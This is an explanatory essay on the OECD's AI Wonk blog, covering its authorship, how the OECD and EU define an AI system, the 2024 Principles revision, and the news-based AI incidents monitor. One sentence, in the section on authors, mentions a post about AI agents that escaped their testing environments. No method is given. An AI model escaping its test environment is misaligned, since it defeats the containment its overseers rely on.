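# The AI Wonk: the OECD.AI Policy Observatory's expert blog

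## What is the AI Wonk, who writes for it and what does it cover?

The AI Wonk is the blog of the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website of data, policy records and tools on artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, runs the site from Paris. OECD staff, members of the organisation's expert network and invited guests write the posts, which take two to ten minutes to read by the site's estimate. The blog covers AI policy broadly, with recent posts on farming, insurance and quantum computing as well as the risks of advanced models.

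The blog builds on the OECD AI Principles, the common name for a Recommendation on AI that the OECD's member governments adopted in May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Five of its points apply to anyone who builds or uses AI and cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Five more apply to governments, which should invest in research, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, shape an enabling policy environment, prepare workers for a changing labour market and co-operate internationally. An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment without legal force. Governments updated the Recommendation's definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the wider text in 2024.

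### From the expert network to the blog

Adam Murray, a US State Department official, wrote in an early post for the OECD that adopting the Principles was "the easy part". He was the first chair of the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), an informal advisory group set up to work out what the Principles require in practice. The OECD's committee on digital policy decided in July 2019 to create the network, which first met at the organisation's Paris headquarters on 26 and 27 February 2020. The network split into three working groups: one on how to classify AI systems, one on good practice under the five values-based principles and one on national policies.

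The OECD formally launched the Observatory on the second day of the same meeting (OECD, 2020), and several speakers explained why they wanted such a site. Makiko Yamada, a Japanese vice-minister, said that officials need to be able to cite comparable material from other countries when they discuss policy at home. Michael Schoenstein, who headed a strategic foresight unit in Germany, argued that without a shared idea of what counts as AI, governments do not know what they are measuring and cannot tell whether their policies work. Much of what the blog later published addresses this problem.

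The blog started later, but its exact start date is hard to determine. Neither the overview of the meeting nor the OECD's shorter account of the launch mentions a blog. The best evidence is the OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI takes off*, posted in June 2020 on the day of that partnership's kick-off meeting. It ends by inviting readers to keep following "our blog", so the blog was running within about four months of the Observatory's launch.

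### The terms on which people write

On the front page of *The AI Wonk*, the OECD describes the blog as a space where ONE AI members and guest contributors share experience and research in "an ongoing conversation about the OECD AI Principles". On its page about the expert network, the OECD similarly says that it wants a wider public dialogue and that experts can use the blog to present current issues. Both descriptions tie the blog to promoting the Principles, so readers can expect plenty of argument about how to apply them and probably little about whether they were a good idea.

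Each post carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) or their member countries. The same disclaimer covers posts by OECD staff, so a staff member's recommendation in a post is not a recommendation by the OECD or its member governments. An OECD report usually has more work behind it than a post, but only texts that governments adopt, such as the Principles, commit them to anything.

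Each post also has a label above it for a type of stakeholder, such as "Government", "Civil society" or "Academia". The labels are a rough guide to the perspective to expect, and the names in the byline are a better clue to who is speaking. Murray's post opens with the statement that the United States is proud to chair the network, but it is labelled "Intergovernmental". A post that presents an OECD working paper is labelled "Academia", presumably because researchers from Oxford University Innovation worked on the paper.

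The OECD is more open about how people join ONE AI. It invites experts for a year at a time, and the network had more than 70 for 2020. The OECD's 37 member countries at the time could nominate people, as could the European Commission and four standing groups that represent business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community at the OECD. OECD staff then add experts where a discipline, region, sex or interest seems underrepresented. A separate working party, made up mainly of national officials, oversees the OECD's work on AI policy. Its published description includes no role in approving blog posts.

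These nomination rules cover only joining the network, not publishing on the blog. The blog's front page doesn't name an editor, explain how to submit or correct a post, or give readership figures. Outsiders cannot tell from it whether the OECD commissioned a given guest post or accepted an offer, how heavily staff edited the text, or what they turned down. Without readership figures, it is also hard to say much about the blog's influence, including whether posts reached the officials they were written for.

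### Who has been writing

The bylines give some idea of the mix of authors. The table below sorts eight posts from July to November 2026, taken from the front page and the OECD's listings of posts by topic. These posts are only a sample, since the topic listings may leave some out.

| Affiliation or label | Date in 2026 | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| "International Organisation" | 19 November | Lucia Russo, David O'Connor, Guillermo Hernández, Takafumi Iwasaki | AI governance in Southeast Asia |
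| "Government" | 25 September | OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government | AI agents that act on a government's behalf |
| "Civil society" | 30 September | Charbel-Raphael Ségerie, Jonathan Salter | Reporting by AI developers and the EU AI Act |
| "Multistakeholder" | 12 October | Celine Caira, Laurie Fitzjohn-Sykes, Paul Fehlinger, Sophie Walker | Investors and trustworthy AI |
| Company (Salesforce) | 16 July | Paula Goldman | Reporting by AI developers |
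| Listing gives names only | 6 July | Victor Gaspar, Katsuyuki Hanai | AI and quantum technologies |
| Listing gives names only | 31 July | Lee Tiedrich | Gaps in the evaluation of AI |
| Listing gives names only | 3 September | Iota Kaousar Nassr, Henrike Mueller | Supervision of AI in finance |

By early December the OECD had added at least three more. Two, *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI*, begin a series on what organisations have reported under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), a voluntary G7 code for developers of advanced AI. The third, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, starts from recent cases in which AI agents escaped their testing environments.

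Eleven posts are too few for percentages, but they do include guest posts from outside the OECD, with a software company and a civil society group both contributing within three months. The posts often cover the OECD's own instruments. Four of the eleven concern the HAIP reporting framework, which the OECD runs, and much of the Southeast Asia post is about an OECD toolkit for governments. Some of the names also recur over many years. Karine Perset and Luis Aranda, who helped to present the Observatory to the experts in February 2020, were both still signing posts in 2026. Tiedrich and Nassr each wrote for the blog in 2025, according to the OECD's older listings.

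The investors post is a fair example of what several kinds of author produce together. In OECD's *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, Caira and three co-authors draw on a June 2026 meeting of a GPAI expert group to ask whether the people who fund AI companies can tell a well-run one from one that merely makes promises. They conclude that investors mostly cannot, because there is no common disclosure framework or set of comparable indicators. Their main figure is that 61% of all venture capital in 2025 went to AI. They also describe a virtuous circle in which trust raises adoption, adoption attracts investment, and investment rewards the safer firms. The 61% figure shows how much money is at stake, but it is not evidence of this circle, since capital could flow into AI at that rate even if investors ignored trustworthiness.

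### Computing power and national capacity

Besides safety and regulation, the blog has published a good deal on what countries need to build or use AI at all. The most concrete of these posts is the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which presents a 2025 working paper on where AI compute is physically located. "Compute" here means the specialised chips and surrounding software needed to train and run AI models. Governments call it a strategic asset, but few track it.

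The researchers chose a method that is inexpensive and easy to check. Commercial cloud companies divide the world into "cloud regions" and publish which types of chip customers can rent in each. The researchers count the regions of nine large providers, which together receive more than 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services, note which types of AI chip are available, and add up the results by country. They exclude private clusters and government supercomputers, mostly because the owners publish too little about them.

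A smaller pilot in 2023 covered six providers and found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, 101 of them in OECD countries. Within the OECD, 13 countries hosted chips good enough to train advanced models, and another four had chips suitable only for running them. The other 21 of the OECD's then 38 members hosted no public cloud compute for AI. That is a surprisingly high number for a group of rich countries, but companies there could still rent chips from abroad. Location matters chiefly when an application needs very fast responses, or when a government wants legal jurisdiction over the machines or the jobs and investment that data centres may bring.

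The more serious weakness is that the method records whether a region has a type of chip, not how many it has, so a region with a handful of advanced chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands. The OECD presents the results as a way to find gaps and warns against reading them as a measure of success, which seems right.

The OECD has since replaced the hand count with an automated one. Software now queries the providers' systems for each "availability zone", a smaller unit than a region, and sorts the chips into four tiers by whether they can train models, fine-tune them, only run them, or do none of these. Each zone takes the tier of its best chip. This gives a more detailed map that the OECD can update regularly, so the 2023 figures are best read as a historical record. The providers still do not disclose chip quantities, and the new data cover only seven companies, with Oracle,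 Huawei and the AI cloud specialist CoreWeave still to be added. The sorting also needs care, because the published list puts one Google chip, the TPU v3, in two different tiers.

Charles Martinet and Yohann Ralle proposed one option for countries without much compute in a December 2025 post, which the OECD lists under the same broad theme. They argue that mid-sized economies can keep some independence from the dominant AI powers if they pool talent and computing capacity across borders. The pilot gives the proposal some support, since it found training-grade chips in only about a third of OECD members. But before joining such a pool, a government would want to know how much computing capacity the members would have between them, which a map of this kind cannot show.

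### Jobs and skills

The blog's posts on work have tended to focus on what people will need to learn. In October 2024, Rosie Hood and three co-authors argued that AI occupations and their associated skills must evolve with the technology. In June 2025, Andreas Schleicher and Sam Mitchell introduced the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a framework for measuring what AI can and cannot do across human tasks. In November 2025, Ayesha Gulley and Airlie Hilliard wrote that AI literacy goes beyond coding and has to include ethical awareness and human oversight. The OECD groups the last two posts under skills, along with a June 2026 post that uses web traffic data from the firm Similarweb to compare how people use chatbots across countries and demographics such as age. Web traffic data suits this comparison, though it probably misses much of the AI that people use inside their employers' own software.

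The case for worrying about skills rested partly on estimates of how exposed jobs were to automation. An earlier OECD policy paper, *Using AI in the workplace*, estimated that the occupations at highest risk of automation made up about 27% of employment in OECD countries. It also reported that four in five workers in the OECD's surveys said AI had improved their performance, and three in five said it had made their work more enjoyable. These findings are compatible because the 27% refers to jobs that technology could in principle take over, while the surveys covered people who still had jobs and were using AI in them.

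In December 2026 the OECD published *The employment impact of AI*, a brief based on new surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries. The surveys do not point to widespread job losses from AI so far, and few firms say that AI played a major part in staff cuts. *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* ("AI rarely leads to dismissals", 2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says that 39% of surveyed employers that use AI had increased their staff over the year and 11% had reduced it, while more than 70% expected no cuts.

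So far, the large exposed share has not led to large displacement. But the 39% should not be read as jobs that AI created, because growing firms may simply be more likely to adopt AI, and a survey of adopters does not capture jobs lost at competitors that fell behind. The brief also finds a larger risk for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and people at large employers. A firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, and a question about dismissals would miss that. The blog's interest in skills still looks justified on this evidence, but the most pressing cases may be people at the start of their careers, whom the 27% was not designed to identify.

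### The OECD as a venue

The blog appears under the OECD's name, and the most obvious objection to settling AI policy at the OECD is that most countries don't belong to it. In 2020, 44 countries adhered to the OECD's AI Principles, including all 37 of its members. AI will also affect countries outside that group, which had no vote on the text.

A second difficulty is that the Principles are not legally binding, so a government can adhere to them and then do very little. Still, OECD texts have influenced policy well beyond the organisation's members. The G20, which includes several large non-members, based its own AI principles on the OECD's. The OECD also credits its 1980 privacy guidelines with shaping privacy law around the world for forty years. The comparison is encouraging, but it is the OECD's own, and when the OECD published it in 2020, it was expressing a hope that the AI Principles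 would have a similar influence.

Companies have had good access from the start. Of the eight people who led ONE AI's first three working groups, three came from industry (Jack Clark of OpenAI, Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft and Barry O'Brien of IBM) and none came from a trade union or civil society organisation. Nguyen and O'Brien were two of the three leaders of the group on the values-based principles, which dealt most closely with how companies ought to behave. Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn were also among the Observatory's first data partners. This arrangement can be defended, because the firms had knowledge and data that governments lacked, and unions and civil society could nominate members of their own. Marc Rotenberg, who spoke for the civil society group at the launch, called the OECD the right place for the work. Even so, being one of more than 70 members gives an organisation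 less influence than helping to set the agenda.

The OECD addresses the question of membership mainly through GPAI. Canada and France conceived this partnership during their G7 presidencies, and it began in 2020 with 15 founding members and a secretariat at the OECD. The founders included India, which does not belong to the OECD, but not China. In December 2024 a GPAI paper proposed merging the partnership with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name, and the two have since become a single partnership. Members take part on equal terms whether or not they belong to the OECD, and more countries may join.

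This lets more countries take part, within limits. A new country needs the consensus of all the existing members, so any one of them can keep it out. The partnership also works under the OECD's rules of procedure, including those for its budget. Taking part as an equal is still better than having no place in the partnership, even if others have already settled how the institution works.

The organisation also works with countries that belong to neither body. The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery*, the November 2026 post by Russo and three co-authors, describes a series of meetings with Southeast Asian governments, supported by Japan and the United Kingdom. These included workshops in Bangkok in 2025 and 2026 to develop the AI Policy Toolkit, which helps a government map its existing policies and choose priorities. According to this account, which comes from the hosts, the participants had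 little interest in more principles and wanted to know how to order their actions, get ministries to work together and adapt foreign examples to local conditions. Their requests could well improve the toolkit, but they gave these governments no say over the Principles it exists to apply.

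## How did the blog explain what counts as an AI system?

A law on AI has to specify which software it covers, and governments can only make their rules compatible if they mean roughly the same thing by "AI". The OECD defines an "AI system" in its AI Principles, and member governments rewrote that definition in November 2023. Two posts on the AI Wonk explain the new wording. *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained* appeared soon after the change. *What is AI?*, a longer post from March 2024, discusses whether anyone can draw a clear line between AI and other software.

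The OECD published the 2023 post because its LinkedIn announcement of the definition had unexpectedly drawn more comments than ever before. The post briefly explains the reasons for each change. The OECD's governing Council had adopted the wording on 8 November, and the post promises more details "later this year", so it dates from the last weeks of 2023. The website The Living Library reposted the opening under the name of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The Digital Government Hub lists the post as an OECD publication under Karine Perset, one of the people who had presented the Observatory to the experts in 2020. Russell and Perset probably wrote it together.

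The 2024 post introduces an explanatory memorandum on the definition as "just released"; the OECD released it on 5 March 2024. It is unclear who wrote the post, but much of the text comes straight from the memorandum, and one paragraph keeps the phrase "in the context of this explanatory memorandum". The OECD's Digital Policy Committee had approved the memorandum in December 2023, according to a report to ministers on the first five years of the Principles (OECD, 2024). This affects how much weight to give the post, because parts of it repeat language that the committee had already approved, whereas the 2023 post is only its authors' explanation.

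### What changed between 2019 and 2023

Aspen Digital's collection of AI definitions includes the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system, and the current version is in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The table shows both alongside *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces on its website.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act |
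|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Operation | the system can "make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
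| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| Environment | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
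| Adaptiveness | not mentioned | systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The most substantial change is probably the removal of "human-defined". The 2023 post explains that a developer may program an objective directly, but that it may also be implicit in rules or emerge through learning. A self-driving car can follow traffic rules without representing their purpose, which is to protect lives. A language model such as ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's ratings of its answers.

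The 2024 post divides objectives more finely. A developer can write them into the system as a mathematical function to maximise, or they can be implicit in rules, such as stopping at a red light. They can also be implicit in training data, in which case the engineers may not know what they are. Some systems start with incomplete information about their objectives and learn them from users, as when a recommender gradually learns someone's taste. The same post maintains that one can always trace a system's objectives back to a human who began its development, even though "human-defined" was removed.

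The 2023 post presents the addition of "content" as a clarification, not an extension to generative AI. Text, images and video are technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions, so the old wording already covered a chatbot. Naming content explicitly means lawyers do not need to argue the point. Replacing "real" with "physical" was a smaller change. A virtual environment is real in the sense that it accepts actions from the system and sends information back, so contrasting "real" with "virtual" was misleading. The new word also matched the language used in other international negotiations.

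Adaptiveness is new to the definition and covers systems that keep changing after release, such as speech recognition that adjusts to its owner's voice. The 2024 post explains that this matters to regulators because the results of a safety test at launch may no longer hold a month later. A full assurance would have to cover every future version of the system under every possible stream of data. Developers can ease the problem by building automatic tests into the updating process, for example to check that a system certified as fair has not become biased. The definition does not require such tests, and a system that never changes after release can still be an AI system.

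### What it means to "infer"

The hardest phrase is "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the blog's explanation of it changed between the posts. The 2023 post describes inference as something a running system does when it takes input from its environment and passes it through one or more models and their algorithms to compute an output. The example is a neural network that recognises objects by performing a long series of additions, multiplications and some nonlinear operations on pixels to produce a label.

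Engineers normally use the word this way, but that meaning makes a weak test. A payroll program also takes input and computes an output with a formula, so the result depends on whether the formula counts as a "model". The account also gives the word "how" little meaning, because a finished network classifies images with a method that training has already produced, rather than working out how to do so each time it runs.

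In the 2024 post, which follows the memorandum here, the phrase also refers to the building phase, when developers or their software derive a model from data and other inputs. That gives "how" a natural meaning, since a machine-learning system arrives at its method during training. It also fits the post's observation that AI researchers see the intelligence in the building of a system, while users see it when the system runs.

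The OECD did not want its wider account to rule out systems whose knowledge comes entirely from people. The post therefore keeps "symbolic" AI, which works with explicit facts and rules that people often write by hand, inside the definition. Its example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, which determine only which moves are legal. Its good moves came largely from its ability to reason about how a game might continue. A system can therefore qualify through what it learned while being built or through the reasoning it does afterwards, and the post sets no minimum for either.

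### Two spam filters

An email filter might follow a rule written by a programmer: if a message contains the word "lottery" and the sender is not in the address book, move it to the spam folder. Another filter might learn to classify new messages from thousands that people have labelled as spam or not spam.

Most of the definition fits both the classifier and the rule. Both run on machines, take a message as input, and produce a decision that changes a virtual environment, the user's mailbox. Both have an objective, which is explicit for the classifier, because its developers told the training software to minimise errors, and implicit for the rule, as it is for the rule about red lights. Both act without anyone approving each decision. The classifier may keep learning when users correct it, but the definition does not require adaptiveness.

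The remaining criterion is inference. Both filters compute an output from an input, so under the 2023 account the hand-written rule could reasonably count as AI if one accepts that it is a model. Under the 2024 account, the classifier clearly qualifies because its model came from data. The hand-written rule probably does not, because the programmer worked out the method and the software does little or no reasoning.

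The distinction is harder to draw when the two filters are more alike. A hand-written filter with a thousand rules and an engine that chains them together to reach conclusions nobody wrote down resembles the symbolic systems that the OECD includes. Both filters might also work by adding up points for suspicious words, with the points chosen by a programmer in one and learned from data by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, in the other. The two could end up with identical points and treat every message identically. Only one would have derived a model from data, and an inspector could not tell which one from the finished software alone.

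The 2024 post acknowledges that there is "no clear red line" between systems that are AI and those that are not, only a continuum of features. It adds that some older technologies, such as software that reads printed text from images, use textbook AI methods even though the public no longer thinks of them as AI. The OECD chose to define an "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is more tangible for policy, but that choice does not remove the continuum.

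### The same words in EU law

In its 2024 report, the OECD told ministers that the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention had adopted the updated definition. This is nearly right for the AI Act, which uses the 2023 wording on objectives, inference, outputs and environments but keeps the OECD's 2019 phrase on autonomy, "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

The OECD had just abandoned that phrase. According to the 2023 post, readers might take "operate with varying levels" to mean that one system's autonomy changes over time, when it was meant to say that autonomy differs between systems. The second sentence of the 2023 wording therefore begins with "Different AI systems". The Act applies the old phrase to a single system, which makes the misreading easier.

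EU lawmakers reduced the problem in *Recital 12*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act, where they describe autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat that independence as a necessary condition, whereas the OECD wrote only that systems vary. The difference is small in practice. The Commission accepts a system that needs a person to type in the input as long as it produces the output by itself, so both spam filters would meet the condition.

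The larger disagreement between the OECD and EU lawmakers is about simple systems. In the 2024 post, the OECD calls its definition inclusive, covering systems "ranging from simple to complex". Its examples of systems with explicit objectives include simple classifiers and planning algorithms. It reasons that a simple system can still be risky, though its safety may be easier to demonstrate. In Recital 12, EU lawmakers separate AI from simpler traditional software and exclude systems that only execute rules defined by people, such as the one-rule spam filter.

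The Commission tried to make that boundary usable. The European Commission approved a draft of the guidelines in February 2025 and adopted them in July. They ascribe "infers how to generate outputs" chiefly to the building phase, so the emphasis has moved a long way from the running system of the 2023 post. They also exclude several groups of software:

- database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards, which process or display data without learning or reasoning;
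- simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average;
- some systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, including linear and logistic regression;
- programs built on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches possible moves with the minimax algorithm and scores positions by a fixed formula.

The chess example is hard to reconcile with the 2024 post, because Deep Blue worked in broadly that way. It also conflicts with the guidelines' own list of logic-based AI techniques, which seems to cover such programs by including search methods and expert systems. The treatment of regression raises a similar problem. The guidelines use a spam filter trained on labelled emails as a clear example of AI, but such filters are commonly trained with logistic regression. The exclusion may apply only to systems whose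 purpose is optimisation, in which case the filter would still count as AI, but the wording is ambiguous.

The Commission also excludes some software that is far from trivial, such as a weather model that uses machine learning to approximate turbulence or cloud physics, reasoning that the learning only makes an established calculation faster. It suggests, too, that long-established use may be a sign that a system does only basic data processing. The OECD had noted that people tend to stop calling a technology AI once it is familiar, but described this as a change in public perception. The OECD's reading describes the technology more consistently. The Commission's gives companies more worked examples to compare their systems with, but these rest partly on age and performance, which are awkward criteria for a field that changes this fast.

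The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The definition also matters less than the length of the argument suggests, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

### Whose influence?

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that most definitions in regulation and technical standards descend from OECD work, which itself drew heavily on the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. The US standards agency NIST, for example, states that it adapted its definition from the OECD's 2019 text and an international technical standard. The paper drew on more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and a search that began with 896 academic papers.

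The OECD and the EU influenced each other's definitions. The 2023 post gives alignment with rule-making in the EU and Japan as a strategic reason for the update, and Sun and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each text moved towards the other.

The posts came after governments had settled the OECD wording, so they could not have shaped it. The evidence of legal influence concerns only the Recommendation and the memorandum. When the Commission explains the two phases of a system's life in its guidelines, it cites the memorandum but neither post. The posts may well have helped officials and companies understand the text, and the response on LinkedIn suggests that people wanted help.

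### The criticism, and the OECD's answer

Sun and colleagues argue that successive OECD documents compounded the ambiguities in the definition and that other bodies then inherited them. Their main example is the word "model". In 2019 the OECD treated a model as a representation of a system's environment, separate from the "operational logic" that turns inputs into outputs. In a 2022 classification framework it merged the two. The 2024 memorandum uses "model" for a component of a system, a representation of something, and any function from inputs to outputs, among other senses. The 2024 post acknowledges that interpretations differ and treats a model as a component of a system.

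This matters in practice because the AI Act gives separate duties to providers of models and providers of systems. Sun and colleagues point to Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT over personal data. The regulator lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, although the disputed data may already have shaped the underlying model. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

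In response to the complaint that the definition is too broad, the 2024 post says that anyone who applies it may add criteria to narrow it for a particular context, and may regulate some kinds of AI more heavily than others. The AI Act does much the same, reserving its heaviest duties for certain uses. In its 2026 position on amending the Act, the European Parliament limited one of these criteria, the term "safety component", to AI likely to affect the health and safety of people or property.

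In the open-source forum thread *Is the definition of "AI system" by the OECD too broad?*, a contributor similarly argued that disputes over borderline programs matter little if the rules for AI and the rules for other software lead to the same result in unclear cases. That is a good defence of a broad definition, at least where lawmakers narrow it carefully. It does not help with "model", though, because a company that has modified someone else's model cannot use extra criteria about risk or context to determine whether it has changed the model or only the system around it. The OECD also deliberately left liability out of the definition, which is reasonable for a non-binding text, but lawmakers who borrow the definition have to address liability themselves.

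### The 2024 revision of the Principles

Governments had changed the definition first because they thought that change was urgent, and left the rest of the Principles to a review due five years after adoption. They adopted the resulting revision on 3 May 2024. The OECD's post *Evolving with innovation* covered the revision on the blog. It gives the number of adherents as 47, including the EU, and calls the Principles a "universal blueprint". The post is promotional in tone, so it helps to read it alongside the revised text.

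Under the new text of the Recommendation, mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD's press release describes these as "robust mechanisms and safeguards". The Recommendation does not specify who decides when a system has crossed the threshold. Governments also added the risks of intentional or unintentional misuse, and of uses that a system's makers did not intend.

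The OECD AI Principles now address misinformation in two places. The first is that organisations that develop or run AI should address false information that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. The second is that mechanisms should support the integrity of information where technically feasible. The blog connects the change to synthetic content, which had become much easier to produce since 2019.

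The passage on responsible business conduct adds to what is expected of companies. They should manage risks systematically at each phase of a system's life and, where appropriate, co-operate with suppliers, users and others affected. The listed risks include harmful bias and threats to privacy, labour rights and intellectual property. Governments moved risk management and the tracing of data and decisions under the principle of accountability, which makes it clearer that somebody is responsible for them.

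The revision changes little on the environment. The 2019 text already mentioned sustainable development and the protection of natural environments, and the revision adds the words "environmental sustainability" to the same sentence. The revision does not set an expectation that developers measure or report the energy their systems use.

The blog post also says that the Principles address tangible risks, such as cyberattacks and privacy violations, "rather than hypothetical scenarios". That understates the revision, which provides for shutting down systems that merely risk causing harm, and such a provision is useful only if someone prepares the means to do so before the harm occurs. The post describes the Principles' lack of legal force as a strength because countries can adapt the text to their own circumstances, but it acknowledges that the effect depends on what countries do with the text.

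According to the OECD's report to ministers, 41 adherents had a national AI strategy by January 2024, and Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye had told the OECD that theirs drew on the Principles. This evidence predates the revision, so it cannot show whether the new provisions on safety or misinformation changed anything. The Digital Policy Committee has until 2029 to report on how governments have applied them.

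## What does the blog say about AI incidents, and how good is the evidence?

The OECD also uses its definition of an AI system to define an AI incident, which is roughly an event in which such a system causes harm. Governments that regulate AI want to know which systems cause harm, how often and to whom, but few people collected this information consistently when the OECD took up the subject. Three posts on the AI Wonk follow the OECD's attempt to collect it. In 2023 the OECD introduced a monitor that searches the news for incidents. In March 2025 Bénédicte Rispal and three co-authors presented a common framework for reporting them. In August 2025 Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, and Kathrin Grosse argued that the framework leaves out information that security specialists need.

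### From a warning to a definition

In the launch post, the OECD wrote that incidents were increasing rapidly and that those in the media were "only the tip of the iceberg". Its examples included biased algorithms, the manipulation of voters and the loss of skilled jobs. It acknowledged that there was little data and that people reported incidents ad hoc. The new tool, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), would give policymakers evidence in real time and help an expert group design a common reporting system.

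The OECD launched AIM before it had settled what an incident was. The definitions followed in May 2024, in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
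- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or series of events in which an AI system could plausibly cause one of these harms. For example, a self-driving car running a red light on an empty street is a hazard, while a self-driving car injuring a pedestrian is an incident.

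Both definitions are broad, because they set no minimum for the harm and many uses of AI could "plausibly" hurt someone. Job losses, one of the OECD's examples at the launch, are not among the four kinds of harm, so a lawful redundancy would probably count only as harm to a community. The OECD lets governments decide which incidents and hazards to address, which is sensible for a text that has to fit many legal systems. But AIM applies the full definitions to every story it processes.

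### How AIM turns news into records

The OECD explains the process in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The text had not changed between September 2025 and 2 December 2026. It describes five steps:

1. **Retrieval.** Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags it with concepts. AIM takes the events with AI-related tags, such as machine learning, self-driving car or facial recognition.
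2. **Classification of events.** A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each event's summary and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. **A check against the articles.** The same models classify each article from its own text, and the event takes the most common label. Suppose AIM first labels an event an incident, but two of its three articles come out as hazards. The event then becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies as either, AIM treats the whole event as unrelated.
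4. **Added metadata.** A third model, o3-mini, reads the top three articles, each from a different outlet, and writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm. AIM ranks outlets within their own countries, so that the press of a few large countries does not dominate.
5. **Grouping.** Software compares the new summary with those already in AIM and picks the ten closest. If o3-mini judges that none of them belongs with the new event, AIM opens a new record.

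The process runs daily on events that are one to four days old. AIM keeps adding articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to become a separate event.

The vote in the third step protects against a single misread article, but its result depends on what journalists chose to write about. In the OECD's example, one article might report an actual injury while the other two discuss what could go wrong next time. The vote would then classify a real harm as a potential one. The method includes no human check that would catch this error, and the OECD does not verify the articles.

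Some of the results are plainly wrong. In June 2026 the front page of the OECD's *AIM* listed as hazards a German system that alerts lifeguards to drowning swimmers and a Mexican students' app that predicts forest fires. The automated explanation for the app was that it "could plausibly lead to preventing an AI Incident", which is the reverse of the definition of a hazard. By August the explanations mentioned a separate category for beneficial uses, which may be meant to correct such errors. The methodology page does not mention this category, so the page probably no longer describes the whole system.

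### Are incidents increasing?

The OECD gives conflicting figures for how much news AIM covers. It cited 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day in the launch post, but just over 150,000 articles a day on the methodology page. Event Registry's coverage may have changed, or someone may have confused sources with articles. The discrepancy matters for any trend in incident counts, because a monitor that scans more news will find more incidents even if nothing else has changed.

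The methodology page also gives inconsistent figures for how many incidents or hazards AIM finds each day. One passage gives around 10, out of about 1,000 AI events analysed, and another gives an average of 30. The total on the front page rose from about 16,133 at the end of June 2026 to about 19,660 in early December, or some 22 a day, which is closer to 30. This is only a rough check, because the OECD has also been reclassifying records from before November 2024, when AIM used older machine-learning methods, which may have added or removed some.

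The claim that incidents are increasing rapidly needs more caution. In September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents* page still referred to an "exponential increase", but the front page of the OECD's *AIM* says that incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. In January 2026 AIM's developers had described that share as stable.

The number of incidents can rise while their share of all AI events falls. If AIM finds 30 incidents among 1,000 AI events in one period and 45 among 2,000 in the next, the number has risen by half but the share has dropped from 3% to 2.25%. The number is more useful to an official deciding how many people should handle complaints. The share helps to separate growth in harm from growth in interest in AI, but it also falls whenever newspapers print more about AI investment. Neither shows whether AI is becoming safer to use. That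 would require comparing incidents with the amount of use, as road safety agencies compare crashes with distance driven.

Another problem is that the total combines incidents with hazards. Of the 20 latest records on the front page in early December, 12 were hazards. Three of these were warnings from prominent people, including Bill Gates and the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service. Five were about the fear that AI will break encryption, and two of those described the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. One worry can therefore produce several records within two days without any AI system having harmed anyone. The OECD now calls AIM a "media discourse monitor", which is more accurate than its June description of AIM as a monitor of incidents and hazards.

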